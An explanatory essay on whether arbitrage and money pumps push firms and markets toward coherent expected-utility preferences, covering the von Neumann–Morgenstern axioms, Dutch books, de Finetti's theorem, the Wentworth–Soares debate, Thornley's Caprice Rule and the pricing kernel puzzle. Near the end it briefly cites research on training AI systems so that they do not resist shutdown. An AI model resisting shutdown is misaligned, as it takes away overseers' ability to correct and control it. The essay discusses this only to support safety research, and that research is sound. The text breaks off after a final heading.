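# Do arbitrage and exploitation make firms and markets coherent?

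## What would it mean for a firm or a market to have coherent preferences?

In economics and decision theory, an agent has coherent preferences when its choices can be described as maximising expected utility. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each possible outcome a number, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. An old argument holds that competition should leave only agents of this kind. On this argument, people whose preferences conflict with one another will accept trades that lose them money for nothing in return. Others will notice and offer those trades, until the losers change their preferences or run out of money. In financial markets, the best-known form of this exploitation is arbitrage, a combination of trades that yields a riskless profit because prices are inconsistent with one another.

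Firms and markets are a natural place to test the argument, since they trade constantly, keep accounts and deal with people who earn a living from other people's mistakes. The result matters for AI because some researchers, including AI Impacts in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), expect the same pressure to push advanced AI systems towards coherence, though how strongly is unknown. Firms and markets have faced that pressure for a long time, so their record is some evidence of its strength.

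### The four axioms

Coherence here means satisfying the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. An agent ranks lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states four axioms, and each has a plain meaning for a company.

Completeness requires the firm to rank every pair of options as better, worse or equally good. A pension company can probably do this for any two share portfolios. But its board may have no view on whether a better safety record is worth more than a new office abroad, which is different from judging the two equal. The encyclopedia entry similarly contrasts portfolios with very different goods, and reports that many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness.

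Under transitivity, a retailer that ranks a site in Leeds at least as high as one in York, and the York site at least as high as one in Hull, must rank the Leeds site at least as high as the Hull site.

The continuity axiom concerns extreme outcomes. If a shipping company could face bankruptcy, an ordinary year or a record year, there must be some probability at which a gamble between bankruptcy and the record year is exactly as good to the company as the ordinary year. A board that refuses any chance of bankruptcy, however small and whatever the gain, violates the axiom. It would also find it hard to send ships to sea, since voyages carry some risk of bankruptcy. The encyclopedia gives the similar example of people who say they would never stake their lives for $10 but then cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

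Independence requires the firm to ignore whatever two options have in common. If a drug company prefers project X to project Y, it must also prefer a 70% chance of X to a 70% chance of Y when the other 30% is a regulator's ban in both cases. People often break this rule, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version of his example, many people choose $2,400 for certain over a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but then choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 replaced by nothing in both options, so no assignment of utilities fits both answers. A finance director breaks the rule in the same way if she gives up some profit to make a near-certain payment certain, but won't give up the same amount for an equal increase in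 probability when the payment is unlikely.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved an equivalence. A firm's ranking satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the firm always ranks lotteries by

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁, and so on. The choice of zero and of unit is free, and everything else follows from the preferences. Suppose the shipping company sets bankruptcy at 0 and a record year at 1. If it is indifferent between an ordinary year and a gamble with a 99% chance of the record year and a 1% chance of bankruptcy, then the ordinary year has a utility of 0.99. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof, for both the existence and the uniqueness of the utilities, in a form that a computer can check.

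The theorem does not show that a coherent firm calculates anything or wants profit. It also takes probabilities as given, whereas most companies must form their own; Leonard Savage extended the result to that case in 1954. AI Impacts points out that any history of behaviour maximises some utility function, provided the function may reward exactly that history. A test of coherence therefore has to fix in advance what counts as a better outcome. For firms, money is a tolerably good measure, since almost anyone would agree that a company that ends up with the same contracts and less cash is worse off.

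### A firm that prefers in a circle

The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with intransitive preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent with strictly less than it started with, even though it finds each trade acceptable. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a professor who pays a dean $20 for each swap among three job contracts and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer.

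A firm can get into the same position by following a rule that looks sensible. Suppose a manufacturer needs one supplier of castings and, under its purchasing rules, staff prefer whichever supplier is better on at least two of three criteria.

| Supplier | Annual price | Defective parts | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100,000 | 3% | 6 days |
| Birch | 110,000 | 1% | 9 days |
| Cedar | 120,000 | 2% | 3 days |

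A firm's preferences can be circular if it compares suppliers on price, delivery and defects and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Suppose Alder beats Birch on price and delivery, Birch beats Cedar on price and defects, and Cedar beats Alder on defects and delivery. The firm then prefers Alder to Birch, Birch to Cedar, and Cedar to Alder.

Suppose the firm has a contract with Alder, and a broker controls access to all three suppliers. Before any castings arrive, the broker offers to replace Alder with Cedar for a fee of 2,000. Under its rule, the firm accepts, because the fee changes neither defects nor delivery. The broker then offers to replace Cedar with Birch for another 2,000. Birch with the fee costs 112,000, still less than Cedar, and has fewer defects, so the firm accepts again. Finally, the firm pays 2,000 to return to Alder, which costs 102,000 with the fee, compared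 with Birch's 110,000. The firm now has its original contract and 6,000 less, and the broker can repeat the same offers.

If the purchasing manager knows the whole sequence of swaps, foresight blocks this version of the exploitation. The manager sees that taking Birch will lead back to Alder with three fees paid. The firm's rule ranks Cedar above that outcome, so the firm pays for one swap and stops at Cedar, having at least received something for its fee.

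But Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump works on an agent who looks ahead. The broker first offers to end the dealing and leave the firm with Alder for a fee of 2,000. If the firm declines, the broker will offer Birch, and if the firm declines that too, a choice between Alder and Cedar. The manager reasons backwards. At the last step the firm would choose Cedar over Alder. Knowing this, it would accept Birch at the step before, since it prefers Birch to Cedar. So the firm is now choosing between Birch and paying 2,000 to keep Alder. Under its rule it prefers Alder even with the fee, so it pays 2,000 for a contract it could have kept for free.

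Gustafsson constructs pumps of this kind against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only an argument that is close to a pump. He aims to show that such preferences are irrational, so he needs only a possible situation in which they are exploited. We would need evidence to know whether brokers actually offer firms such sequences of trades.

### Two desks, one loss

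A firm with inconsistent beliefs about chances is similarly exposed to a Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the firm, that together lose money however events turn out.

Imagine a betting firm with two desks. One sells tickets for 0.40 each that pay 1 if it rains on Saturday. The other sells tickets for 0.50 each that pay 1 if it stays dry. A customer who buys one of each pays 0.90 and collects 1 whether or not it rains, so the firm loses 0.10 on every pair.

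Suppose the rain desk puts the chance of rain at 38% and the dry desk puts the chance of a dry day at 48%. Each desk expects to earn 0.02 per ticket, and each has consistent beliefs, but the firm's two prices are inconsistent with each other. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that an agent who will buy or sell at the same price avoids a sure loss only if its prices obey the laws of probability, which require the prices for an event and its opposite to add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on Dutch books gives the reverse case, in which an agent pays 0.51 for each of two opposite tickets and so spends 1.02 to receive a certain 1.

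A sure loss here means a loss that is certain if the bets take place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that an incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker and can always refuse to bet. The same inconsistency can also work in the agent's favour. If the two desks bought tickets at 0.40 and 0.50 instead of selling them, the firm would gain 0.10. But a customer seeking profit will choose the direction that costs the firm money.

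### Whose preferences?

The two desks raise the question of what the firm prefers, as opposed to its staff. This question does not arise for a single person. Nau and McCardle's *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (1991) offers a usable answer by treating an agent's values as public knowledge only to the extent that the agent will trade on them at declared prices. This suggests looking for a firm's preferences in the prices it posts, the trades it accepts or refuses, and the rules by which it approves investments, such as a minimum rate of return. For a market, it suggests looking at the trades an outsider can make with willing participants.

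A group's preferences can be incoherent even when each member's are coherent. Suppose three directors choose among the same suppliers by majority vote. The first ranks them Alder, Birch, Cedar; the second Birch, Cedar, Alder; and the third Cedar, Alder, Birch. Each ranking is transitive, but Alder beats Birch, Birch beats Cedar, and Cedar beats Alder, each by two votes to one. The board's preferences therefore form the same cycle as those in the purchasing manual.

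Market prices can also be consistent when many of the traders are not. Philip Dybvig and Stephen Ross, in a 1987 passage that *Arbitrage and Equilibrium* reproduces, observe that a few rational traders can bid away arbitrage opportunities even when a great many others act on impulse. Consistent prices are therefore weak evidence that the people in the market are consistent.

Inferring preferences from conduct has a drawback. As the encyclopedia's decision-theory entry notes, if preference is nothing more than choice, completeness holds automatically, because an agent always ends up doing something. A single decision by a firm can hardly reveal incoherence. The evidence has to come from patterns across several decisions, and from comparing what the firm pays in one place with what it accepts in another.

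### Three standards

People who call a market efficient or a firm rational may have any of three standards in mind, and evidence that it meets one is often poor evidence that it meets another.

The least demanding standard is consistent prices, which means that no combination of purchases and sales at the prices posted at a given moment gives a sure profit. The betting firm would meet this standard if it sold both tickets at 0.50.

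A system is inexploitable if no outsider can extract resources from it for nothing by any means, including trades made at different times. A dealer that buys used lorries at 50,000 every Monday and sells them at 45,000 every Friday never posts two conflicting prices on the same day. But anyone who buys from it on Friday and sells back on Monday gains 5,000 per lorry. Conversely, the two betting desks could keep their bad prices and stop the losses by allowing each customer only one ticket, provided customers could not pool their tickets.

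To fully maximise expected utility, a system must be safe from exploiters and must also never pass up a sure gain, meaning a combination of trades that would leave it strictly better off. Nate Soares illustrates the second requirement with an example about peppers and mushrooms in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, an exchange between two AI alignment researchers. The example is easy to adapt to a firm with a northern and a southern division, each of which can veto a deal that leaves it worse off. One deal takes a lorry from the north and gives the south two cranes. Another gives the north three lorries and takes two cranes from the south. The north vetoes the first deal and the south vetoes the second. Together, the deals would have left the firm with two more lorries and the same number of cranes.

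Outsiders can't use trades to drain this firm's resources, because any division that would lose from a trade can block it. But the firm still doesn't act like a single agent that wants more lorries. In the dialogue, Soares replies that sufficiently sensible parties would accept both deals and share the surplus. In this case, the north would hand over a lorry. It is unclear whether real divisions would do this.

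### Loss to an exploiter and profit forgone

The betting firm and the divided firm both end up poorer than they could have been, but they face different pressures to change. The betting firm's 0.10 goes to a customer, who has reason to come back with more money and keep buying until the firm changes something. Nobody gains the divided firm's two lorries, so no one has an interest in repeating the episode, and the firm's accounts show no loss. Any pressure would have to come from an owner who notices, or from a rival that takes such deals and can charge less as a result. AI Impacts gives a related case of a company that has three chief executives in succession, each with different priorities. It expands into textiles under one and cuts them under the next, wasting a good deal of effort even though no one is scheming against it.

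A firm can also lose money to a better-informed trader without being incoherent. Gustafsson requires that an exploiter use no knowledge the victim lacks. If a customer wins money from the rain desk because they have a better forecast, the desk's prices may still have been consistent.

### From inconsistency to coherence

Nau and McCardle describe arbitrageurs as predators whose activity selects for agents that look rational, and they call the idea conventional wisdom. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, still treats a single principle as the basis of rationality across the different branches of the field. For exploitation pressure to do this work on a real firm, however, four things have to happen in sequence:

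- the inconsistency exists in what the firm actually does;
- someone can profit from it after paying the costs of doing so;
- the victim loses enough for the loss to matter;
- the victim responds by becoming coherent, and not in some other way.

The sequence can fail at any step. If the betting firm's prices add up to 1, there is nothing to exploit. If each ticket carries a handling charge of 0.06, a customer would pay 0.12 in charges to gain 0.10, and so doesn't buy. If customers buy a thousand pairs a day, the firm loses 100 a day. That loss would ruin a kiosk but might go unnoticed at a company that earns 50,000.

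AI Impacts lists conditions that mostly concern how an agent responds to exploitation. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which is hard when it is spread across many separate decisions. It also has to give the problem priority, be motivated by the prospect of loss to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. A firm with two proud desk managers and no common superior may be unable to change its preferences.

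A firm that sees the loss can stop it in several ways. It could make the desks agree on one probability of rain, which would be a step towards coherence. It could also limit each customer to one ticket, ban the customer who keeps buying pairs, raise both prices until no pair is worth buying, or close a desk. A manager in a hurry would probably start with the ban, which would leave the desks still disagreeing about the weather. If the firm does nothing and fails, the average coherence of the surviving firms may rise a little, but only if its customers move to firms that price rain more consistently than it did.

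## Does a market without arbitrage behave like one expected-utility maximiser?

If the betting firm changes its two prices so that no customer can profit for certain, it will trade as though one person with one estimate of the chance of rain had set them, even if its desks' estimates differ. The same holds for a whole market, but in both cases only for small trades made at a single moment. A utility function for the market would also have to account for large trades, and for trades made after some participants have grown richer and others poorer. Researchers disagree about whether markets have such a function.

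### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti's result about betting prices is a special case of a more general theorem. Nau and McCardle state it for an agent facing finitely many possible states of the world, exactly one of which will occur. A gamble gives the agent a payoff, possibly negative, in each state. The agent accepts a gamble if it would let an opponent choose any small stake and then honour the result. Nau and McCardle assume that an agent who accepts two gambles separately will also accept them together. This assumption is reasonable when the stakes are too small to affect how the agent feels about other bets.

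Suppose an agent accepts the gambles x₁, x₂ and so on. No combination of them loses money in every state if and only if there is a probability distribution π under which each gamble has an expected value of at least zero:

π(1)xₖ(1) + π(2)xₖ(2) + … + π(n)xₖ(n) ≥ 0 for every k,

where xₖ(1) is the payoff of gamble k in state 1, π(1) is the probability of that state, and n is the number of states.

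The betting firm sold rain tickets at 0.40 and dry tickets at 0.50. It loses 0.60 on a rain ticket if it rains and gains 0.40 if it doesn't, so the sale has a non-negative expected value only if the chance of rain is at most 40%. It gains 0.50 on a dry ticket if it rains and loses 0.50 if it doesn't, so for that sale the chance of rain must be at least 50%. No probability meets both conditions, which is why a customer could take 0.10 from the firm for certain. If the dry desk raised its price to 0.65, any chance of rain between 35% and 40% would meet both conditions, and the sure profit would disappear.

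One half of the proof is short. If a probability distribution gives each accepted gamble an expected value of at least zero, then every combination of those gambles also has an expected value of at least zero. A combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value, so no such combination exists.

The other half uses geometry. With two states, we can plot each gamble as a point on a graph, with its payoff in the first state on the horizontal axis and its payoff in the second on the vertical axis. The accepted gambles and all their combinations fill a wedge with its tip at the origin, while the gambles that lose in both states fill the lower-left quarter. If the wedge and the quarter don't overlap, a straight line through the origin separates them. Its equation is π(1)x(1) + π(2)x(2) = 0, and we can choose the signs so that the sum is at least zero for every accepted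 gamble. Neither π(1) nor π(2) can be negative, because the line would then cut through the lower-left quarter. Dividing both by their sum turns them into probabilities. With more than two states, a flat surface called a separating hyperplane replaces the line.

### Why prices don't reveal beliefs

The distribution π need not match what the agent believes. Suppose the agent thinks that state θ has probability p(θ), and will have wealth w(θ) if it occurs. A small gamble x then changes the agent's expected utility by roughly the sum of p(θ)u′(w(θ))x(θ) over all states. Here u′ is marginal utility, the value to the agent of one more pound. The agent accepts the gamble if this sum is at least zero, so the distribution that describes its bets is

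π(θ) = p(θ)u′(w(θ)) / Σₛ p(s)u′(w(s)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all states s. Economists call these risk-neutral probabilities, because someone who held them as beliefs and valued every pound equally would think the prices fair.

Suppose an orchard owner thinks the chance of a spring frost is 50%, and an extra pound would be worth twice as much to her after a frost. Her risk-neutral probability of frost is (0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 67%, so she would pay up to 67p for a ticket that pays £1 if there is a frost. A man with no orchard who values a pound equally in either case, but thinks the chance of frost is 67%, would pay the same. An outsider who sees only what they will pay can't tell that their beliefs differ.

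Offering them more bets doesn't help. Nau and McCardle discuss a 1988 paper in which Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed that virtually any method of inferring beliefs from transactions has this problem when the person already has a stake in the event. To separate the two, an observer would need independent knowledge of both the person's utility function and their wealth in each state.

Trade also brings people's risk-neutral probabilities together. If the orchard owner's is 67% and a bank's is 40%, the bank can sell her frost tickets at 50p and both will be better off. As she buys more tickets, she has more money after a frost, so an extra pound matters less to her then and her risk-neutral probability falls. The bank's rises because it has less money after a frost. If people can trade claims on every state at no cost, they will keep trading until their risk-neutral probabilities are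 equal, although they may still disagree about how likely a frost is.

Kadane and Winkler called this result "startling and unreasonable". Nau and McCardle think it is harmless, and compare economists to physicists studying heat. Physicists can measure temperature, which becomes equal in objects that touch, but have to infer entropy. In Nau and McCardle's view, economists can describe rational behaviour by what people will trade, and don't need to isolate beliefs.

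### Many distributions can fit the same prices

A complete market, where people can trade a claim on every possible state, has only one risk-neutral distribution. Nau and McCardle regard incomplete markets as normal, because trading is costly and there are too many possible states for each to have its own market.

Suppose a share index stands at 100, and in a year it will stand at 80, 100 or 120. The interest rate is zero, and people can trade only cash and the index. A probability distribution fits these prices if it gives the index an expected value of 100, so 80 and 120 must be equally likely. The chance that the index ends at 100 can be anything from zero to one. A ticket that pays 1 if the index ends at 100 could therefore sell at any price between 0 and 1 without creating an arbitrage.

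Now suppose people can also trade an option to buy the index at 100 in a year's time. It pays 20 if the index reaches 120 and nothing otherwise. If the option costs 4, the risk-neutral probability of 120 must be 20%. The probability of 80 must then also be 20%, which leaves 60% for 100. Adding the option therefore leaves only one possible risk-neutral distribution.

Incomplete preferences have the same effect as missing markets. The firm that sells rain tickets at 0.40 and dry tickets at 0.65 will in effect sell a bet on rain at 0.40 and buy one at 0.35, but won't trade at prices in between. Nau and McCardle think most people are like this. If everyone could rank every pair of options, they argue, any chance meeting between two people would set off "a flurry of barter and gambling".

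A market can have a narrower gap than its members. Suppose three traders quote prices for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains:

| Trader | Will buy at | Will sell at |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Ben | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.41 |

An outsider can sell to Ben at 0.38 or buy from Cat at 0.41. The probabilities that fit all three traders' prices run from 38% to 41%, a narrower range than any one trader's. If Cat cut her selling price to 0.35, no probability would fit all three traders' prices, and the outsider could buy from her, sell to Ben and keep the 0.03 difference.

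### "Bayesians are made, not born"

Nau and McCardle conclude from results like these that rationality is primarily a property of the market and only secondarily of its members. They argue that because arbitrageurs profit from inconsistent traders, people who acquire their trading rules by imitation and adaptation come to look like expected-utility maximisers without calculating anything. They write that "Bayesians are made, not born," where Bayesians are people who hold consistent probabilities and revise them in light of evidence.

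They support this with a theorem that an economy with many goods has no arbitrage if and only if there are prices at which nobody wants to trade any further. The proof requires only that people who would accept certain trades would also accept mixtures of them, not that their preferences be complete or even transitive. Once the economy is in this position, everyone appears to be maximising utility.

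But this appearance holds only for the goods people have at the time. The theorem gives each person a value for a little more of each good, given what they have now. It doesn't rank other allocations, so it can't show that a person or a market would choose consistently after a large trade. It also doesn't test the historical and psychological claim that people acquire their rules under pressure from the market.

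Nau's 2025 book applies the no-arbitrage principle to ambiguity and social choice as well as to markets and games. When he announced it to other decision theorists in *New book* (2025), he acknowledged that it covers a restricted range of cases, mostly with monetary payoffs and finitely many states. He also said he wasn't trying to explain how people behave in the laboratory or on the street. He idealises cases where people already express their judgements as numbers and act on them, which describes an options exchange better than a company board.

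### Peppers and mushrooms

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, became interested in this subject when he asked what utility function the world's financial markets had. He recalls in *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 post written with David Lorell, that he at first decided they didn't have one, even though nobody could exploit them.

His debate with Nate Soares included an example with two goods and two traders. Alice ranks her possible holdings by the square of her peppers multiplied by her mushrooms. Bob ranks his by his peppers multiplied by the square of his mushrooms. Suppose a mushroom costs 3 peppers. Alice will stop trading when she has 6 peppers for every mushroom, and Bob when he has 1.5. (Soares's written version of the debate gives these ratios to the wrong traders.)

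An outsider now offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns almost everything, with 20,000 mushrooms and 120,000 peppers, the trade would halve her mushrooms and multiply her peppers by 1.5. That would multiply her score by 1.5² × 0.5, or 1.125, so she accepts. If Bob owns almost everything, with 20,000 mushrooms and 30,000 peppers, the trade would halve his mushrooms and triple his peppers. That would multiply his score by 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, so he refuses. The market's response to the same offer therefore depends on who is rich.

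The two cases also differ in the total number of peppers, so a utility function over totals might still explain the difference. To rule this out, suppose the market holds 120,000 of each good in both cases. If Alice owns almost all of both goods, a mushroom is worth half a pepper to her, so she'll trade one mushroom for one pepper. If Bob owns almost all of both, a mushroom is worth two peppers to him, so he'll refuse the same trade. Since the totals are identical, no utility function over totals can produce both choices.

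Wentworth interpreted this as incompleteness. Neither trader will hand wealth to the other, so the market never moves from either distribution to the other. Soares replied that looking at totals was a mistake. A utility function for the market could rank the ways of dividing goods between Alice and Bob, and it could reasonably value a gain to Alice differently from a gain to Bob.

This leaves the question open, because a market whose members can each veto a loss may still turn down pairs of trades that would together leave everyone better off, as the firm with lorries and cranes did. Soares expected capable traders to avoid this, often without side payments. Suppose a coin toss will decide between two offers, one that gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and one that gives Bob $1 million and costs Alice $1. Both have good reason to promise in advance to accept whichever offer comes up.

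Wentworth objected that real financial markets are full of people who coordinate badly. Soares agreed that many current systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. They therefore nearly agreed about existing markets, and the open question was what more capable participants would do.

### A contract over pizza

Soares eventually persuaded Wentworth that having incomplete preferences is a disadvantage. *Why Not Subagents?* argues this using the example of two friends, John and David, who are sharing a cheese pizza. They are offered several chances to swap their current pizza for one with a random topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. The table gives their utilities and the chance of ending with each topping after three offers, if each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings.

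| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance without a contract | Chance with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. No utility function describes the pair's choices. If the pair valued two toppings equally whenever they wouldn't exchange them in either direction, they would value mushroom the same as anchovy and anchovy the same as pepperoni. They would then have to value mushroom the same as pepperoni, yet they do exchange mushroom for pepperoni.

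Before any offers arrive, the friends can sign a contract. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. This could be bad for David if offers of pepperoni were much more common than offers of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell therefore make the contract random, with probabilities that keep the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. In the case above, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 7/9. The contract then shifts 4.8 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else. Each friend gains 0.048 in expected utility.

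After the random draw, a utility function describes the pair. If David has given up his veto, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he has kept it, pepperoni and anchovy are tied. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* cites John Harsanyi's theorem that if a group satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Here, any weight for David between one-third and two-thirds gives the first ranking, and a weight of exactly two-thirds gives the tie.

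The same trick should work whenever a group prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third. As long as the group has such options, another contract would benefit its members. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences are stable only if a utility function can describe them. They present this as an informal argument and list several weaknesses. The argument works only if the friends agree about which offers are likely and bargaining doesn't break down. The friends also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which would be odd behaviour for one person, though less odd if someone else designs the trading rules.

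The post ends by challenging economists, most of whom, it claims, deny that real markets have a representative agent (a single imagined expected-utility maximiser whose choices would match the market's). If they are right, the missing contracts would produce gains, and someone who arranged them could keep a share. This is a good reason to expect some such contracts to appear. But the arranger would have to find the parties, get them to agree on shares and enforce the agreement. With millions of traders who keep their preferences to themselves, that could easily cost more than the contracts are worth.

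### Thornley's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the comments that the argument depends on a particular decision rule. John and David compare each offer only with the pizza they have, and refuse it if either of them likes it less. An agent with incomplete preferences could instead consider every available sequence of trades. It would rule out any sequence that was worse than another by at least one of the agent's standards and better by none, then choose arbitrarily among the rest. Thornley calls this the Caprice Rule.

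An agent that follows it and has a mushroom pizza will take anchovy if it knows it will be offered pepperoni next. It therefore never ends up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. It still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, so it avoids the loss without becoming an expected-utility maximiser.

Thornley sees this as a dilemma for the argument for completeness. Agents that look ahead can follow the Caprice Rule and don't need a contract. Those that don't look ahead never find out what they missed, so the loss gives them no reason to change.

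Wentworth answered that agents rarely know which trades they'll be offered. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain future offer as part of a lottery. If there is an even chance that pepperoni will be offered after anchovy, accepting anchovy is a gamble, and an agent that can't rank this gamble against mushroom makes no mistake by choosing either.

Wentworth also suspected that the rule would gradually complete the agent's preferences, since every arbitrary choice restricts later ones. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a formal answer for a choice rule of this kind. If no new options appear as the agent moves through its decisions, its preferences don't become any more complete. If new options do appear, the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another permanently limits how far the process can go. Thornley conceded that an agent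 with incomplete preferences may have no objection to completing them. This matters to his own research, because *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training AI systems to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they don't resist being shut down.

The Caprice Rule works less well for a market than for a single agent. It rules out keeping the mushroom pizza, but it allows the pair to stop at anchovy, since David prefers anchovy to pepperoni. If John agrees to the first exchange and David then refuses the second, John ends up worse off than when he started. He would be wise to get David's promise first, but then they would again be relying on a contract. Traders who each look after their own holdings face the same risk, so without binding agreements they will probably keep refusing trades that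 would eventually have benefited them all.

### When a representative agent exists

Under some conditions, ordinary trade alone makes a market act like one agent. The pepper market failed to because its two traders had different tastes. If Bob ranked goods as Alice does, they would both hold peppers and mushrooms in the same proportion, and it would make no difference to an outsider which of them was rich.

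In a 1968 study of syndicates, which Nau and McCardle cite, Robert Wilson showed that a group acts as if it had a utility function if its members share the same beliefs and divide their risks efficiently. That function usually changes when the members divide their income differently, but it stays the same if an extra pound increases every member's tolerance for risk by the same amount, which may be zero.

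Nau and McCardle give an example where the amount is zero, so each trader's risk tolerance doesn't change with wealth. The traders have different beliefs, but all expect share returns to follow a bell curve. If options and similar claims cancel out across the market, the market's risk-neutral distribution is also a bell curve. Its precision, the inverse of its variance, is an average of the traders' own estimates, weighted by each trader's risk tolerance.

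For instance, suppose there is only one share. A trader with a risk tolerance of $100 expects its return to have a standard deviation of 20%, and one with a tolerance of $300 expects 10%. Their precisions are 25 and 100, so the market's precision, which is their average weighted by risk tolerance, is 81.25, giving a standard deviation of about 11%. Transferring money from one trader to the other doesn't change this average. In reality, a millionaire will usually risk more dollars than a student, and people's tolerance for risk is unlikely to rise with their wealth at exactly the same rate.

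In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv asked the stricter question of when a group has a representative agent with the same kind of preferences as its members. They found that such an agent is impossible for most of the utility functions economists commonly use, including those of people who discount the future at a constant rate.

A board with two directors shows why. With each year of delay, a pound loses half its value to one director and 10% of its value to the other. If the board gives them equal weight, it values a pound in one year at £0.70 today and a pound in two years at £0.53. Someone who discounted at a constant rate and also valued a pound in one year at £0.70 would value a pound in two years at £0.49.

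The board may also reverse its decisions. Suppose a project will cost £100 a year from now and return £138 a year after that. Today the board approves it, because 138 × 0.53 is about 73 and 100 × 0.70 is only 70. When the time comes to pay, the board applies equal weights again and cancels the project, because 138 × 0.70 is less than 100. It could avoid the reversal by keeping the weighted sum it used at the start. But as time passed, that sum would increasingly favour the more patient director, and the other might want to renegotiate. A weighted sum of utilities, like the one in Harsanyi's theorem, keeps such a group consistent only while its members stand by their original agreement.

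### What utility function do index options imply?

Options on share indices offer a more direct test because they exist for many exercise prices, so they come fairly close to completing the market for claims on the index. In 1978, Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed how to recover the risk-neutral distribution from the prices of these options. If we plot the price of an option to buy the index against its exercise price, the curvature of the line at each level is proportional to the risk-neutral probability of that level.

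Researchers can then estimate the actual probabilities from past returns. Since the risk-neutral probability is proportional to belief times marginal utility, dividing it by the actual probability should give the market's marginal utility at each level of the index, up to a constant. Economists call this ratio, adjusted for interest, the pricing kernel. If the market acts like one risk-averse investor who holds the index, the ratio should fall as the index rises, because an extra pound is worth less to a richer investor.

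The three-level index can illustrate both possible results. Its option prices implied risk-neutral probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The table compares these with two invented sets of actual probabilities.

| Index level | Risk-neutral probability | Actual probability, case A | Ratio, case A | Actual probability, case B | Ratio, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | 10% | 2.00 | 15% | 1.33 |
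| 100 | 60% | 50% | 1.20 | 65% | 0.92 |
| 120 | 20% | 40% | 0.50 | 20% | 1.00 |

In case A, the ratio falls throughout, as it would for a risk-averse investor. In case B, it rises between 100 and 120. An investor with this marginal utility would seek fair gambles over that range, which is hard to reconcile with the usual caution of people who buy shares.

In a 2000 study, Jens Jackwerth found a pattern like case B in S&P 500 options. Before the October 1987 stock market crash, the implied investor was risk-averse at every level of wealth, and less so when richer. After the crash, the implied investor was risk-seeking at some levels of wealth. This became known as the pricing kernel puzzle.

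Option prices can show this puzzle without allowing arbitrage. De Finetti's theorem requires only that some probability distribution fits the prices, and the same distribution fits both cases in the table. A market can therefore be free of arbitrage and still fail to behave like a risk-averse investor.

It is harder to tell whether the market has failed the test or the researchers have estimated its beliefs badly. Prices don't separate beliefs from marginal utility, so researchers have to estimate the beliefs from other evidence. If they could choose the beliefs freely, they could reconcile any option prices with any increasing utility function. Past returns are a doubtful guide to what investors expect, especially after a crash. In 2018, Matthew Linn, Sophie Shive and Tyler Shumway used a method designed to reflect what investors knew when they set the prices, and reported a ratio that mostly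 fell as theory predicts. That year, Horatio Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth reported that the puzzle remained in a test that also used forward-looking probabilities.

Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth also surveyed attempts to explain the puzzle. Some keep a single investor but let him care about more than the level of the index. If he also dislikes volatility, for example, he may value an extra pound highly after a large rise as well as after a large fall, since both tend to happen in turbulent markets. Others replace the single investor with traders who hold different beliefs and may all be risk-averse. The evidence therefore counts most strongly against a representative agent who cares only about the level of the index and expects the future to resemble the past, but it doesn't exclude a more complicated representative agent.

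Jackwerth himself thought the most likely cause was the mispricing of options that pay out when the market falls sharply. In a simulation, a strategy that exploited the mispricing earned unusually high returns, even after he allowed for trading costs and further crashes. But someone who sells insurance against a crash can lose a lot if one occurs. A customer who bought pairs of tickets from the betting firm faced no such risk, and would have had much less reason to hesitate.

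## How quickly and completely do traders remove inconsistent prices?

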